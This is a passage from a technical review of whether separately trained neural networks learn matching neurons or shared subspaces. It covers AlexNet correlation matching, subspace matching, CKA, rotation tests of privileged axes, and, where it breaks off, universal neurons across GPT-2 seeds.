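Their table contains evidence that training was at least part of the problem. A mapping with no penalty can use any weights, including those found with a penalty, so its error should be the lowest in each column. Instead, its error is higher than the error at λ = 10⁻⁴ in every layer, and in conv5 it is even higher than the error at λ = 10⁻¹, where the mapping probably predicts nothing. Overfitting could cause this, but each prediction has at most 384 weights and each image supplies 169 positions in these layers, so it seems more likely that training stopped too early or used unsuitable settings.

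The match rates support the same conclusion. If a neuron has a correlation of r with its partner, a linear prediction from that partner alone removes a fraction r² of the variance. The average one-to-one correlation in conv5 is 0.38, so predicting each neuron from its partner would remove at least 15% of the error on average. The best mapping layer for conv5 removed only about 9%, although it could use all 256 neurons.

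The failure in the deeper layers therefore doesn't show how those layers are organised. Most neurons in conv4 might be combinations of three or four neurons in the other network, or dense mixtures of hundreds, or might have no counterpart at all. Poorly trained mappings would look much the same in all three cases. Using better-fitted mappings and more models, Kapoor and colleagues found that rotations align the layers of two vision networks better than reordering the neurons does, and nearly as well as unrestricted linear maps, so matching single neurons misses some of what two networks share.

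### Small groups of matching neurons

If a few neurons in one network predict a few in the other, the two groups may carry the same information, combined differently across their neurons. A group's activations span a subspace, which is the set of all patterns that weighted sums of those activations can produce.

Li and colleagues looked for such groups in two ways. The first, used on conv1, clustered all 192 neurons from the two networks by their weights in the sparse mapping layer. It joined the pair with the largest prediction weight, then kept joining the neurons or clusters with the largest average weight between them until one cluster remained. Most of the smallest clusters contained one neuron from each network. Slightly larger ones contained several from each, and the paper shows two examples with four neurons per network.

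The second method, spectral clustering, used correlations instead of prediction weights, so it could also cover the deeper layers. It divides neurons into groups so that correlations are high within groups and low between them. In conv1, it grouped edge detectors by orientation, with separate clusters for the two diagonals. In conv2, one cluster had four neurons from Net1 and three from Net2 that responded to green objects, and another had three from each network that responded to red and magenta objects. In the green cluster, the two networks used different numbers of neurons for what looks like the same job, which Li and colleagues had suggested as a reason for bad one-to-one matches. Some other clusters contained neurons from only one network.

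From these results, Li and colleagues concluded that the networks learn the same small subspaces but span them with different individual neurons. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) still cites their paper for finding both individually similar features and shared subspaces with different axes.

The evidence for shared subspaces is weaker than the evidence for matching neurons. A clustering program produces clusters from almost any data, and Li and colleagues did not run it on shuffled or rotated activations for comparison. They also identified what the neurons in each cluster had in common by looking at pictures. Seven neurons that respond to green objects are clearly related, but those from one network span the same subspace as those from the other only if each set can reproduce the other's activations, which the clustering does not measure. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018)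 later tested the idea of shared subspaces more strictly.

### Average activations

Li and colleagues also compared the neurons' average activity. Within a layer, the most active neuron's average was ten to a hundred times that of the least active. When they sorted each network's averages from highest to lowest, the four curves looked alike. Their abstract calls the distributions "almost identical", but their supplement describes only a rough correspondence. The top neuron's average ranged across the four networks from 98 to 130 in conv1 and from about 49 to 120 in conv2.

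Networks can have similar curves without having the same neurons, because sorting discards which neuron had which average. In Net1, the two most active conv1 neurons responded to plain areas of black or light blue, but none of the eight most active neurons in Net2 or Net3 did. The most active edge detector was horizontal in Net1 and Net4 and vertical in Net2 and Net3. In conv2, a horizontal-line detector had an average activation of 121.8 in Net1, while similar neurons averaged about 27 in Net2 and Net4.

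In every network, conv1 neurons that respond to broad, smooth patterns were more active than neurons that respond to fine detail. Li and colleagues attribute this to natural photographs having more energy in coarse patterns than in fine ones. Networks trained on the same data can thus have similar overall statistics even where their individual neurons differ. The line detectors also show why a measure that ignores scale, such as correlation, suited this study.

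### Local and distributed codes

The paper's most ambitious claim concerns an old debate about whether neural networks represent a concept with one neuron or with many. Li and colleagues began their 2016 conference presentation with the "grandmother neuron", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. A network with such neurons has a local code. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity over many neurons represents each concept, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

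Li and colleagues used their comparisons to distinguish three cases:

- A neuron with a close one-to-one match is evidence of a local code. Its direction in activation space must be important or independent enough for another network to learn it again.
- A neuron without a close match that a few neurons in the other network predict well is evidence of a slightly distributed code.
- If predictions needed dense combinations of the whole layer, the code would be fully distributed. Each neuron would then be just one of many possible axes for a large subspace.

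They concluded that conv1 and conv2 use a mix of local and slightly distributed codes. They drew no such conclusion about conv3 to conv5, where the mapping layers failed.

This is a reasonable inference about what recurs, but "local" has an unusual meaning here. In the debate about grandmother neurons, it usually describes what a neuron responds to, whereas Li and colleagues use it for neurons that another network also learns. A neuron that responds to both wheels and faces would count as local if it appeared in both networks, but even a perfect face detector would not if it appeared in only one. Li and colleagues mention wheel-and-face neurons but leave open whether they recur. The usual meaning is not settled either. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) describes widespread confusion about what a grandmother cell is, since some definitions allow it to respond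 to several categories as long as one activates it most.

Another difficulty is that a comparison between two networks describes the relationship between them, and does not show which of them has the distributed code. Suppose network A has four neurons that each represent one of four uncorrelated features, and network B has four neurons that each mix all four features equally:

| Neuron in B | Mixture of A's neurons |
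|---|---|
| B1 | (A1 + A2 + A3 + A4) / 2 |
| B2 | (A1 + A2 − A3 − A4) / 2 |
| B3 | (A1 − A2 + A3 − A4) / 2 |
| B4 | (A1 − A2 − A3 + A4) / 2 |

If we ignore the nonlinearity, no neuron in A has a correlation above 0.5 with any neuron in B, but four neurons in either network are enough to predict each neuron in the other perfectly. By the criteria above, both networks have a slightly distributed code for these features, even though A represents each feature with a single neuron. To discover this we would have to know what the features are, or find other networks that share A's neurons.

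### The missing rotated baseline

Li and colleagues did not compare their match rates with a rotated baseline or with untrained networks. Some of the correlations above 0.5 could therefore come from structure that the two layers share as a whole, rather than from matches between individual neurons.

The size of this effect depends on how many independent directions a layer's activations vary in. If the activations in conv1 varied equally in about 20 directions, the best of 96 random mixtures of Net2's neurons would typically correlate at about 0.5 with any given Net1 neuron, and the threshold would not distinguish matching neurons from random mixtures. With 96 directions, the best correlation would usually be around 0.25. Li and colleagues did not measure the number of directions. Natural images could make it fairly low, because neighbouring pixels are similar and coarse patterns account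 for much of the variation.

A high correlation is not by itself evidence that two networks learned the same neuron, as an experiment on other image classifiers shows. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, computed one-to-one match scores for networks of various widths on a smaller image dataset. Except in the narrowest networks, two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained ones did. The untrained networks had learned nothing, so their similarity had to come from the images and the architecture. The specific scores don't carry over to AlexNet.

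The missing baseline gives little reason to doubt the low match rate in conv4, because subtracting a baseline could only reduce the 8% of neurons that had a partner with a correlation above 0.5. But without a baseline, conv4's average correlation of 0.37 is hard to interpret, since random mixtures might correlate as well. Subtracting a baseline could lower conv1's 83% match rate the most.

However, separate evidence suggests that conv1's neurons are more than arbitrary mixtures. Khosla and Williams displayed the 64 first-layer filters of another trained AlexNet before and after a random rotation. The original filters included many clean edge detectors, which almost entirely disappeared after the rotation. If the first layer's axes were arbitrary, we would not expect edge detectors to line up with them in one network, let alone in both Net1 and Net2. For conv2 to conv5, where filters are much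 harder to interpret by eye, we can't tell from the match rates alone whether the networks learned matching neurons or only a shared space with arbitrary axes.

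## Matching groups of neurons in VGG and ResNet classifiers

Groups of neurons can match even when their individual neurons do not. Suppose one network has two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, a and b, and another has the neurons (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The highest correlation between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other is 0.71. But the sum of the second network's neurons divided by √2 is a, and their difference divided by √2 is b, so you can compute each pair exactly from the other.

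Li and colleagues looked for such groups by clustering, which could not confirm that two groups span the same space. Wang, Hu and colleagues devised a precise test for this in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*. They applied it to two families of image classifiers deeper than AlexNet: VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers, and ResNet, in which each block adds its result to its input.

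### When two groups match

Let X be a group of neurons in one network and Y a group in the same layer of the other. Wang and colleagues call the two groups an ε-approximate match if

dist(z_x, span(Y)) ≤ ε‖z_x‖ for every neuron x in X, and

dist(z_y, span(X)) ≤ ε‖z_y‖ for every neuron y in Y

Here z_x is the activation vector of neuron x, ‖z_x‖ is its length, and dist is its distance from the nearest weighted sum of the other group's activation vectors. With ε = 0, every activation vector in each group must be an exact weighted sum of the other group's vectors, as in the example above. The test uses weighted sums because the next layer computes weighted sums of its inputs. If two groups span the same space, a neuron in the next layer could receive the same input from either.

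The union of two matches is also a match, because extra neurons can only improve the predictions. The union of all matches is therefore a match too, called the maximum match. The maximum matching similarity is the share of the two layers' neurons that belong to the maximum match.

A layer could score 1 on this measure because every neuron has its own partner, or because the two layers match only as a whole. To tell these cases apart, Wang and colleagues define a simple match as one that is not a union of smaller matches. They prove that every match is a union of simple matches (the decomposition theorem) by splitting a match into smaller ones until no piece can be split further. If two networks have the same neurons, each simple match contains one neuron from each network. In the a-and-b example, the only simple match contains two neurons from each.

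Simple matches can overlap. If one network has neurons a and b and the other has a and a + b, the two copies of a form a simple match. All four neurons form another, because b and a + b match only when both copies of a are included.

### The pruning algorithm

The algorithm for finding the maximum match starts with every neuron in both layers and removes those that fail the test:

1. Remove each neuron in network A that the remaining neurons in network B cannot predict to within ε.
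2. Remove each neuron in B that the remaining neurons in A cannot predict to within ε.
3. Repeat until neither step removes anything.

The neurons left at the end form a match by definition. The algorithm never removes a member of the maximum match, because the neurons that predict that member are still present.

One removal can cause others. Suppose a, b, c and d are uncorrelated features of equal variance, and ε is 0.5:

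| Neuron | Activation | Distance at the start | Distance when tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | a | 0.71 | 0.71 | removed |
| A2 | b | 0.71 | 0.71 | removed |
| A3 | c | 0 | 0 | kept |
| B1 | (a + b)/√2 | 0 | 1 | removed |
| B2 | d | 1 | 1 | removed |
| B3 | c | 0 | 0 | kept |

At the start, A1 and A2 together predict B1 perfectly. But B1 alone can't predict either of them, so both are removed, which leaves nothing to predict B1. The maximum matching similarity is 2/6, or 0.33.

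A second algorithm finds a simple match that contains a particular neuron. It starts from the maximum match, removes some other neuron and prunes again. If the chosen neuron is still in the match, the algorithm continues with the smaller match. Otherwise, it puts the removed neuron back. It stops when it has tried every neuron. The result can depend on the order in which neurons are removed, so Wang and colleagues ran a randomised version several times for each neuron and collected the matches it found.

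### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For each experiment, Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different seeds and averaged the similarity over all pairs. They trained VGG and ResNet networks of several depths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. These networks reached accuracies between 91.1% and 95.3%. They also trained VGG16, a 16-layer version, on ImageNet. They recorded the activation vectors on validation images, after the ReLU.

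The maximum matching similarity was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. It varied little between pairs of networks, so an unlucky pair of seeds can't explain the low similarity.

Similarity was higher near the input. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shared images and to the small number of weights in each early filter. A first-layer VGG filter covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, so it has only 27 weights. Before the ReLU, the layer's 64 neurons can therefore span at most 27 dimensions plus a constant. Almost any two sets of 64 such filters would span the same space, even if the networks had learned nothing similar.

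Similarity was sometimes also high near the output, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the networks' similar final answers. VGG16 on ImageNet was an exception, and they suggest its lower accuracy was the reason.

Even where the maximum match was large, small simple matches were rare. Layers near the output matched mostly in large blocks rather than neuron by neuron. Wang and colleagues found a few small simple matches in fully connected layers and displayed the images that most activated the neurons in those matches. But they concluded that almost no single neurons or small groups learn similar representations, even near the input or output.

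### Why this looks bleaker than the AlexNet result

Li and colleagues found that 83% of the neurons in AlexNet's first layer had a partner with a correlation above 0.5. Much of the contrast comes from a stricter standard. For activations with a mean of zero, a neuron passes Wang and colleagues' test only if its correlation with the best prediction from the other group is at least √(1 − ε²):

| ε | Unexplained variance allowed | Correlation required |
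|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.87 |
| 0.87 | 75% | 0.5 |

Li and colleagues' threshold for a single partner therefore corresponds to an ε of 0.87. Using many neurons in a prediction makes the test easier to pass, but probably not by enough. Even the best mapping layer for AlexNet's conv1 left about a third of the error, equivalent to an average ε of about 0.57.

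Wang and colleagues did not subtract the means, so these correlations are only a guide. If a neuron's mean equals its standard deviation, its squared length is twice what its variance alone would give, and a correlation of 0.71 is enough at ε = 0.5, provided the prediction also gets the mean right. For neurons that are usually inactive, the mean is small compared with the standard deviation, so the table is nearly right.

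A conference reviewer of *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* observed that high similarity appeared only at ε = 0.5, and asked how to interpret ε. The reviewer also noted that two layers might share some combinations of all their neurons even though no subset of one matches a subset of the other. For example, if half of the directions in each layer are shared exactly, all directions have equal variance, and every neuron mixes them evenly, then each neuron's distance from the other layer's span is 0.71 of its length. The maximum match is therefore empty at ε = 0.7 but contains every neuron at ε = 0.72.

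A scarcity of small simple matches is also hard to interpret, as a construction in the study's supplement shows. Wang and colleagues used it to prove that the number of simple matches can grow exponentially. In a version with 64 neurons per network and ε = 0.3, every neuron has its own partner with a cosine similarity of 0.91 (the correlation, if activations are centred). But each partner alone leaves a distance of 0.42, above ε, and the test succeeds only when at least 32 pairs help to predict one another. The smallest simple matches therefore contain 32 neurons from each network, even though the one-to-one partners are good by the standards of most matching studies.

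Any two neurons with a cosine similarity of at least √(1 − ε²) would match each other and remain after pruning, so a near-zero maximum match in the middle layers still implies that such pairs are very rare there. This is consistent with the low match rate in AlexNet's conv4.

### Measures that ignore rotation

Wang and colleagues ended by asking whether separately trained networks learn different representations or whether subspace matching is a poor measure of similarity. Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, argued for the second answer. The paper gives a two-neuron example of networks that are meant to have identical outputs but hidden layers that don't match. The example doesn't work as printed, because for the input (1, 1) one network outputs (0, 0) and the other (1, 1). But Theiss and colleagues later showed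 that the general point is correct by building networks that compute the same function with very different hidden layers. Johnson also argued that two hidden layers should count as the same if their spans are isomorphic, meaning that an invertible linear map connects them. This criterion is too loose, because any two spaces of equal dimension are isomorphic.

A stronger challenge came from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They introduced centred kernel alignment, or CKA, as a way to compare whole layers. If X and Y are tables of centred activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, the linear version is

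CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating either layer changes nothing, so the a-and-b example scores 1. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, and for each layer looked for the most similar layer in another copy. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time. Linear regression managed 45.4%, and several methods based on canonical correlations, which ignore all invertible linear maps, managed between 1.4% and 15.1%. They presented this as evidence against the view, which they attributed partly to Wang and colleagues, that intermediate layers have little in common.

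Both results can be true because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose two layers of 512 neurons share 10 directions, each with variance 1, and each layer has 502 private directions, each with variance 0.02. If every neuron mixes its layer's directions evenly, about half of its variance comes from the private directions. Its correlation with the best prediction from the other layer is then 0.71, and the maximum match at ε = 0.5 is empty. But CKA is 0.98, because it weights directions by their squared variances, which add up to 10 for the shared directions and only 0.2 for the private ones.

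Kornblith and colleagues found something similar in real networks. The shared subspace consisted mainly of the highest-variance directions and had far fewer dimensions than the layer. In the last pooling layer, which has 64 neurons, the shared subspace had about 10 dimensions, which matches the number of categories in CIFAR-10.

CKA can also be low when every neuron matches. Suppose a and b are uncorrelated signals with equal variance. If one network's neurons are a and 0.1b, and the other's are 0.1a and b, each neuron has a partner with a correlation of 1. CKA is only 0.02, because the first network's activity varies mostly with a and the second's mostly with b. A CKA score is therefore weak evidence about individual neurons, whether it is high or low.

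*Dogs aren't Cars*, from a 2026 challenge on comparing representations, also questions what a high CKA score between whole layers means. It argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images. When the images span many categories, agreement about categories dominates, so two competent classifiers can look alike simply because both separate dogs from cars. But shared categories can't explain all the similarity between networks. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) compared networks trained on different sets of random labels and found a common encoding over a range of layers. For networks in general, it reports that similarity gradually vanishes in deeper layers.

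Another problem is that raw CKA is above zero even for unrelated layers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this baseline grows with the number of neurons relative to the number of inputs. With 512 independent neurons of equal variance per layer, it is about 0.34 for 1,000 inputs and about 0.05 for 10,000. Gröger and colleagues recommend estimating the baseline by shuffling the inputs of one network. Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks are more similar across seeds, but some of that increase could come from the rising baseline.

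Kapoor and colleagues compared vision models, including VGG and ResNet networks, across seeds. When they fitted a rotation or a linear map and scored it on new images, the average correlation was above 0.5 even in the deeper layers. Most or all of the neurons in a layer with an average correlation of 0.6 could still fail a test that requires 0.87, even though the layer is fairly well aligned on this scale. Much of the similarity came from training. Trained networks had an average score after rotation about two and a half times that of untrained networks in the first half of the network, and about six times in the second half.

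In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi prove that the pattern in the a-and-b example, where one network's neurons are a rotation of the other's, cannot hold exactly through successive ReLU layers when the task uses the nonlinearity. Suppose that, in each of two adjacent layers, an invertible linear map plus a constant converts one network's values before the ReLU into the other's. Then every neuron whose value crosses zero on the task's inputs, and whose output the next layer uses, must match a single neuron in the other network, up to scale. This is because ReLU creates a kink where a neuron's value crosses zero. Neurons a and b create kinks at a = 0 and b = 0, while their rotated counterparts create them at a + b = 0 and a − b = 0, and no linear map in the next layer can move a kink. Trained networks match only approximately, but Yamins and Nayebi also prove that many neurons must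 still match approximately if the mismatches between layers are small enough. The correlations that Kapoor and colleagues measured in deep layers leave much larger mismatches, so we cannot infer from the exact theorem how many neurons match there.

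## Are the neuron axes special? Rotation tests in vision networks

You can describe a position on a map by its distance north and east, or by its distance north-east and south-east. You can likewise describe a layer's activations along different sets of axes, one of which has an axis for each neuron. Rotating the axes gives every neuron a new activation vector but leaves the distances between inputs in activation space unchanged. If the neuron axes are no different from the others, there is little reason to expect single neurons to recur from seed to seed. If they are special, rotating one network's activations should make them match another network's neurons less well.

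### The argument from the nonlinearity

The case for special axes starts from the design of the network and has three steps:

1. An elementwise nonlinearity breaks a layer's rotation symmetry.
2. The architecture therefore singles out the neuron axes.
3. Training may therefore place features on those axes.

Step 1 is algebra. In a layer without a nonlinearity, we can apply any invertible matrix A and let the next weights undo it, since W_out A⁻¹ A W_in = W_out W_in. With a nonlinearity σ in between, this works only if some invertible matrix B satisfies

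σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z

because the next weights can then undo B. Godfrey and colleagues call the set of all such matrices A the intertwiner group of σ. It contains the permutations whatever σ is. For ReLU, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) states, the group consists of the matrices

A = PD

where P is a permutation matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Reordering and positive rescaling are therefore a ReLU layer's only linear symmetries.

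The proof needs only three kinds of input. Let e_j be the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere.

- For z = −e_j, ReLU(z) is 0, so ReLU(−Ae_j) must be 0 too. Column j of A therefore has no negative entries.
- For z = e_j, the equation says that column j of B equals column j of A. So B = A.
- For z = e_j − e_k, ReLU(z) is e_j, so max(A_ij − A_ik, 0) must equal A_ij in every row i. If A_ij is positive, A_ik has to be 0.

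Each row of A thus has at most one positive entry. Because A is invertible, it has exactly one positive entry in each row and column, so A has the form PD.

Rotations preserve lengths, so any rotation in the group must have D equal to the identity, which makes it a reordering. A randomly chosen rotation is almost never a reordering. Transformations in the group don't change a matching score based on correlation, but other rotations can.

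*Relative Representations* (2024) presents such symmetries as a theoretical explanation for why networks with different starting weights develop similar structure. The algebra doesn't fully support this explanation, because the symmetry group consists of changes that leave one network's function intact, and two training runs may produce networks that are not related by any such change.

A common objection to step 2 is that the choice of axes makes no difference, because the next weight matrix can absorb any invertible map. Khosla and Williams reply that this overlooks the nonlinearity, which acts along particular axes. If we rotate the activations after the ReLU, the next weights can indeed rotate them back, but the rotated activations will usually include negative numbers, which a ReLU layer can't produce.

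The objection does hold for neurons that never switch off. If several ReLU neurons are positive on every input, ReLU does nothing to them. Any rotation of that group is then possible, as long as the biases are adjusted to keep the values positive. How strongly the architecture singles out the axes therefore depends on how much the network uses the nonlinearity.

### Does training use the axes?

Step 3 is an empirical claim, because the algebra doesn't determine whether features align with individual neurons. One reason to expect them to align is that when a feature has its own neuron, the neuron's bias can remove weak, noisy values of that feature without affecting any other. But features may not align if the network has more features than neurons, or if it computes something useful from mixtures of features.

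InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, has ReLU neurons throughout, which give it a privileged basis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from 2026, the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata recalls that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. After some ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of them were. A privileged basis was evidently not enough to make InceptionV1's individual neurons represent recognisable features.

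*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested step 3 most directly, using small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. In an ordinary network the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so we can't tell whether activations line up with the neurons themselves or with the axes of the nonlinearity. To tell these apart, Bird built activation functions that act along other axes.

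To see which directions the activations pointed in, Bird swept a cone around the planes defined by pairs of the nonlinearity's axes and counted the activation vectors inside it. In the main example, a layer of 24 neurons in a network trained on handwritten digits, the cone reached about 26 degrees from its centre line. Random directions in 24 dimensions almost never fall inside such a cone, and the untrained network's counts were very low. After training, the counts peaked when the cone pointed along the nonlinearity's axes. Bird found no alignment with the neuron axes when the nonlinearity acted along other axes.

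Bird also ruled out some simpler explanations. No nonlinearity before the measured layer could have squeezed its activations towards the axes, so the clustering had to come from the learned weights. Bird chose the optimiser and starting weights so that neither would favour particular axes.

These results support the idea that architecture influences where activations cluster after training, at least in small autoencoders. But the activations clustered on only some of the available axes. In some planes a peak contained about 90% of the data, and in many others almost none. Bird also notes that alignment over a whole dataset suggests but doesn't establish that individual neurons have single meanings, and that earlier studies of the question disagreed.

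### What matching across seeds can show

Even if one autoencoder's activations line up with its axes, a second autoencoder might use its axes differently. Khosla and Williams distinguish two hypotheses about networks trained from different starting weights. Under the convergent basis hypothesis, the networks learn similar neurons. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, they learn similar subspaces, but their axes are rotated arbitrarily relative to each other.

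A symmetry argument explains why rotating one network can tell these apart. If the architecture, starting weights and training rule all treated the neuron axes like any others, training would be equally likely to produce a given layer in any orientation. Rotating the layer would then not change, on average, how well it matched a layer from another run. So if matches are reliably better in the original axes, at least one of those three factors must favor them.

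A network's axes can be special even if rotating them does not change the matching score. Suppose the data contain ten independent features and each network has room for five. One network has a neuron for each of features 1 to 5, and the other has a neuron for each of features 6 to 10. Every neuron lines up with a feature, so each network has a privileged basis. But no neuron in one network correlates with any neuron in the other, and rotation makes no difference to the score. A lack of matches is therefore evidence against convergence, but it does not rule out a privileged basis in each network.

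Matches above the rotated baseline don't show why the axes are special, since optimisers can favour particular axes too. They also don't show whether people can interpret the neurons. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, separate the claim that axes recur across systems from the claim that they line up with interpretable features.

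### Rotating ResNet20

Khosla and Williams ran the test on ResNet20 and VGG16 classifiers. They drew a random rotation Q and applied fractions of it, written Q^α, where α runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). A rotation turns the space by some angle in each of a set of perpendicular planes, and Q^α multiplies each angle by α, so if Q turns one plane by 120 degrees, Q^0.5 turns it by 60. At each value of α, they rotated one network's activations and recomputed its soft matching score with the other network. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, the score should, on average, stay the same as α increases.

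They made three comparisons:

| Networks compared | What differed |
|---|---|
| ResNet20 and ResNet20, both trained on CIFAR-10 | The seed |
| ResNet20 and VGG16 | The architecture |
| A network trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CIFAR-100 | The training images and categories |

The score fell with rotation in every comparison, including between seeds in both an early and a late convolutional layer. Khosla and Williams conclude that the axes of different networks are aligned at above-chance levels, and describe the bases as "similar (though obviously not identical)". They plotted the scores as curves but did not state the size of the drop, which matters for judging how many neurons match. For comparison, if a layer of 64 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance were compared with an exact copy of itself, a full random rotation would lower the score from 1 to under 0.3. A much smaller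 drop could come from a few closely matched neurons or from many weakly matched ones.

The result is compatible with Wang, Hu and colleagues finding almost no matches in similar networks, because their test was much stricter. If rotation lowered a layer's average correlation from 0.4 to 0.3, the layer would pass the rotation test, but most of its neurons would fail the stricter one.

Rotation can also lower the matching score when no neuron has an individual match. Activations recorded after a ReLU are never negative, and a bright, high-contrast image tends to raise many of them at once. Suppose each of the 64 neurons in two networks is the sum of a shared signal with variance 1, such as contrast, and private noise with variance 3. Every neuron in one network then has a correlation of 0.25 with every neuron in the other, so no neuron has a partner of its own. A random rotation gives the shared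 signal a positive sign in about half of the coordinates and a negative sign in the rest, so the soft matching score falls to about 0. A semi-matching score that ignores signs rises instead, because some rotated coordinates happen to carry much more of the shared signal than any original neuron did.

| Score | Original axes | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Soft matching | 0.25 | about 0 |
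| Semi-matching, ignoring signs | 0.25 | about 0.4 |

The symmetry argument still holds in this example, because ReLU makes the neuron axes special by making activations positive along them. But the drop in the soft matching score is not evidence that particular neurons recur. Untrained networks could show how large this effect is, because contrast still drives their neurons even though they have learned nothing. Khosla and Williams report no such control, but the high match scores of Brown, Vyas and Bansal's untrained networks suggest that it could matter.

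### Vision, hearing and sensory cortex

*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025; full study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) used a version of the test that is less open to this problem. This broader study covered convolutional networks trained on natural sensory stimuli and recordings from several brain systems. According to De Varda and colleagues, who borrowed its method for language models, the method uses semi-matching, counts negative correlations as well as positive ones, and scores each pair on held-out stimuli. Ignoring signs would have favoured the rotated axes in the contrast example, so a drop after rotation is harder to explain away under this procedure.

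Khosla and colleagues found that axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks that differed in architecture and learning objective, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense, such as vision. These comparisons are in one way a stricter test than comparing seeds, because the systems differ in much more than their starting point. An accident of one architecture can't fully explain agreement between networks with different architectures.

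Comparing the original axes with the best possible rotation gives some idea of how strongly networks agree. Random rotations provide a floor for the agreement score, and the rotation that maximizes the score provides a ceiling. If networks shared all their neurons, the original axes would reach the ceiling. According to de Varda and colleagues, the original axes come much closer to it in convolutional networks and the sensory areas of the human brain than in the residual streams of language models. But they don't reach it, which fits what Kapoor and colleagues found for vision networks.

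Khosla and colleagues also report that the privileged axes have computational advantages. Representing features along them improves generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. It also takes fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages. For example, if one of four neurons is active, the layer's state is (1, 0, 0, 0). Mixing the four evenly can turn this into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). All four neurons are then active, and a later neuron needs four connections instead of one to recover the original signal. These reductions in activity and wiring are a reason for features to lie on a network's axes. They don't explain why two networks learn the same features, because the reductions could be just as large if each network learned different ones. *Contravariance Theory* attributes the agreement to the constraints of the task.

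The comparisons with brains need more caution when the recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so agreement between voxels in different people shows that patches of cortex have similar preferences but can't show that single biological neurons do.

Even so, measures that are sensitive to axes seem to detect something in these data that looser measures miss. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers, two convolutional and two using transformers, with the fMRI responses of four people to 1,000 photographs. They measured responses in the ventral visual pathway, long associated with recognising objects, and in the dorsal and lateral pathways. When they used linear regression to predict the responses, all the classifiers and pathways ranked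 alike. The soft matching score favoured the convolutional networks over the transformers as models of the ventral pathway, and for every classifier it was higher in the ventral pathway than in the other two, as neuroscientists would expect of networks trained to recognise objects. But this comparison involved no rotation, so it is better evidence that the measure is useful than that the axes are privileged.

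### Training networks to seek or avoid another network's axes

If networks converge on certain axes because those axes help with the task, forcing a network away from them should lower its accuracy. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested this on CIFAR-10. They trained each network to classify images while either maximising or minimising the soft matching score between one of its layers and the same layer of a reference network. They trained 100 AlexNets and 80 MyrtleCNNs, another convolutional design, for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) each.

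For every layer, the networks that sought the reference's axes classified images more accurately than the networks that avoided them (p < 10⁻⁴), and the gap was wider in deeper layers. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that privileged axes help networks perform the task under constraints such as nonlinear activation functions. They also see the result as relevant to the brain, where some neurons respond selectively to faces, places or food. The importance of these things to people may not fully explain this selectivity, because artificial networks also develop category-selective neurons without any information about which categories are important.

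Srivastava and colleagues give significance levels for the gap but no accuracies, so its size can only be estimated roughly. Each test had 18 degrees of freedom, which means 20 networks per layer, presumably ten seeking and ten avoiding. With groups of ten, a p-value below 10⁻⁴ requires the averages to differ by more than about 2.2 times the typical spread within a group. The groups are therefore clearly separated, but the difference in accuracy could still be small, because networks with the same design often perform very similarly, as the four AlexNets of Li and colleagues did.

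The interpretation is less secure than the gap, because the soft matching score depends on what information a layer carries as well as on its axes. A network can lower its score by keeping the useful information but rotating it. It can also do so by discarding information that was useful to the reference, which would reduce accuracy even if the axes didn't matter. The networks trained to align also had an advantage, since a trained network's activations are a detailed guide to solving the task, which could be especially helpful in a run of only 20 epochs.

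A cleaner experiment would train some networks to match the reference in its original axes and others to match a randomly rotated copy of it. Both targets would contain the same information and the same distances between images. The matching would have to use values before the ReLU, because a ReLU layer can't output the negative values that a rotated copy would contain. If the networks given the rotated target were still less accurate, the choice of axes would have to be the cause.

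## How many neurons recur across GPT-2 seeds

Gurnee and colleagues counted how many neurons in language models have a counterpart in another network. A drop in an average matching score can show that a layer's axes matter, but it doesn't give this count. They used Stanford researchers' replications of OpenAI's GPT-2, five small and five medium, each trained from a different seed on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a more varied collection of text, and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the four others of the same size. For GPT-2 medium, that is about 9.7 billion pairs of neurons for each pair of models.

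### The count

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Excess correlation is the average margin by which a neuron's correlation with its best match exceeds the rotated baseline. They also counted universal neurons in Pythia-160M.

| Model | Layers | Neurons | Universal share | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 36,864 | 4.16% | about 1,530 |
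| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 98,304 | 1.23% | 1,253 |
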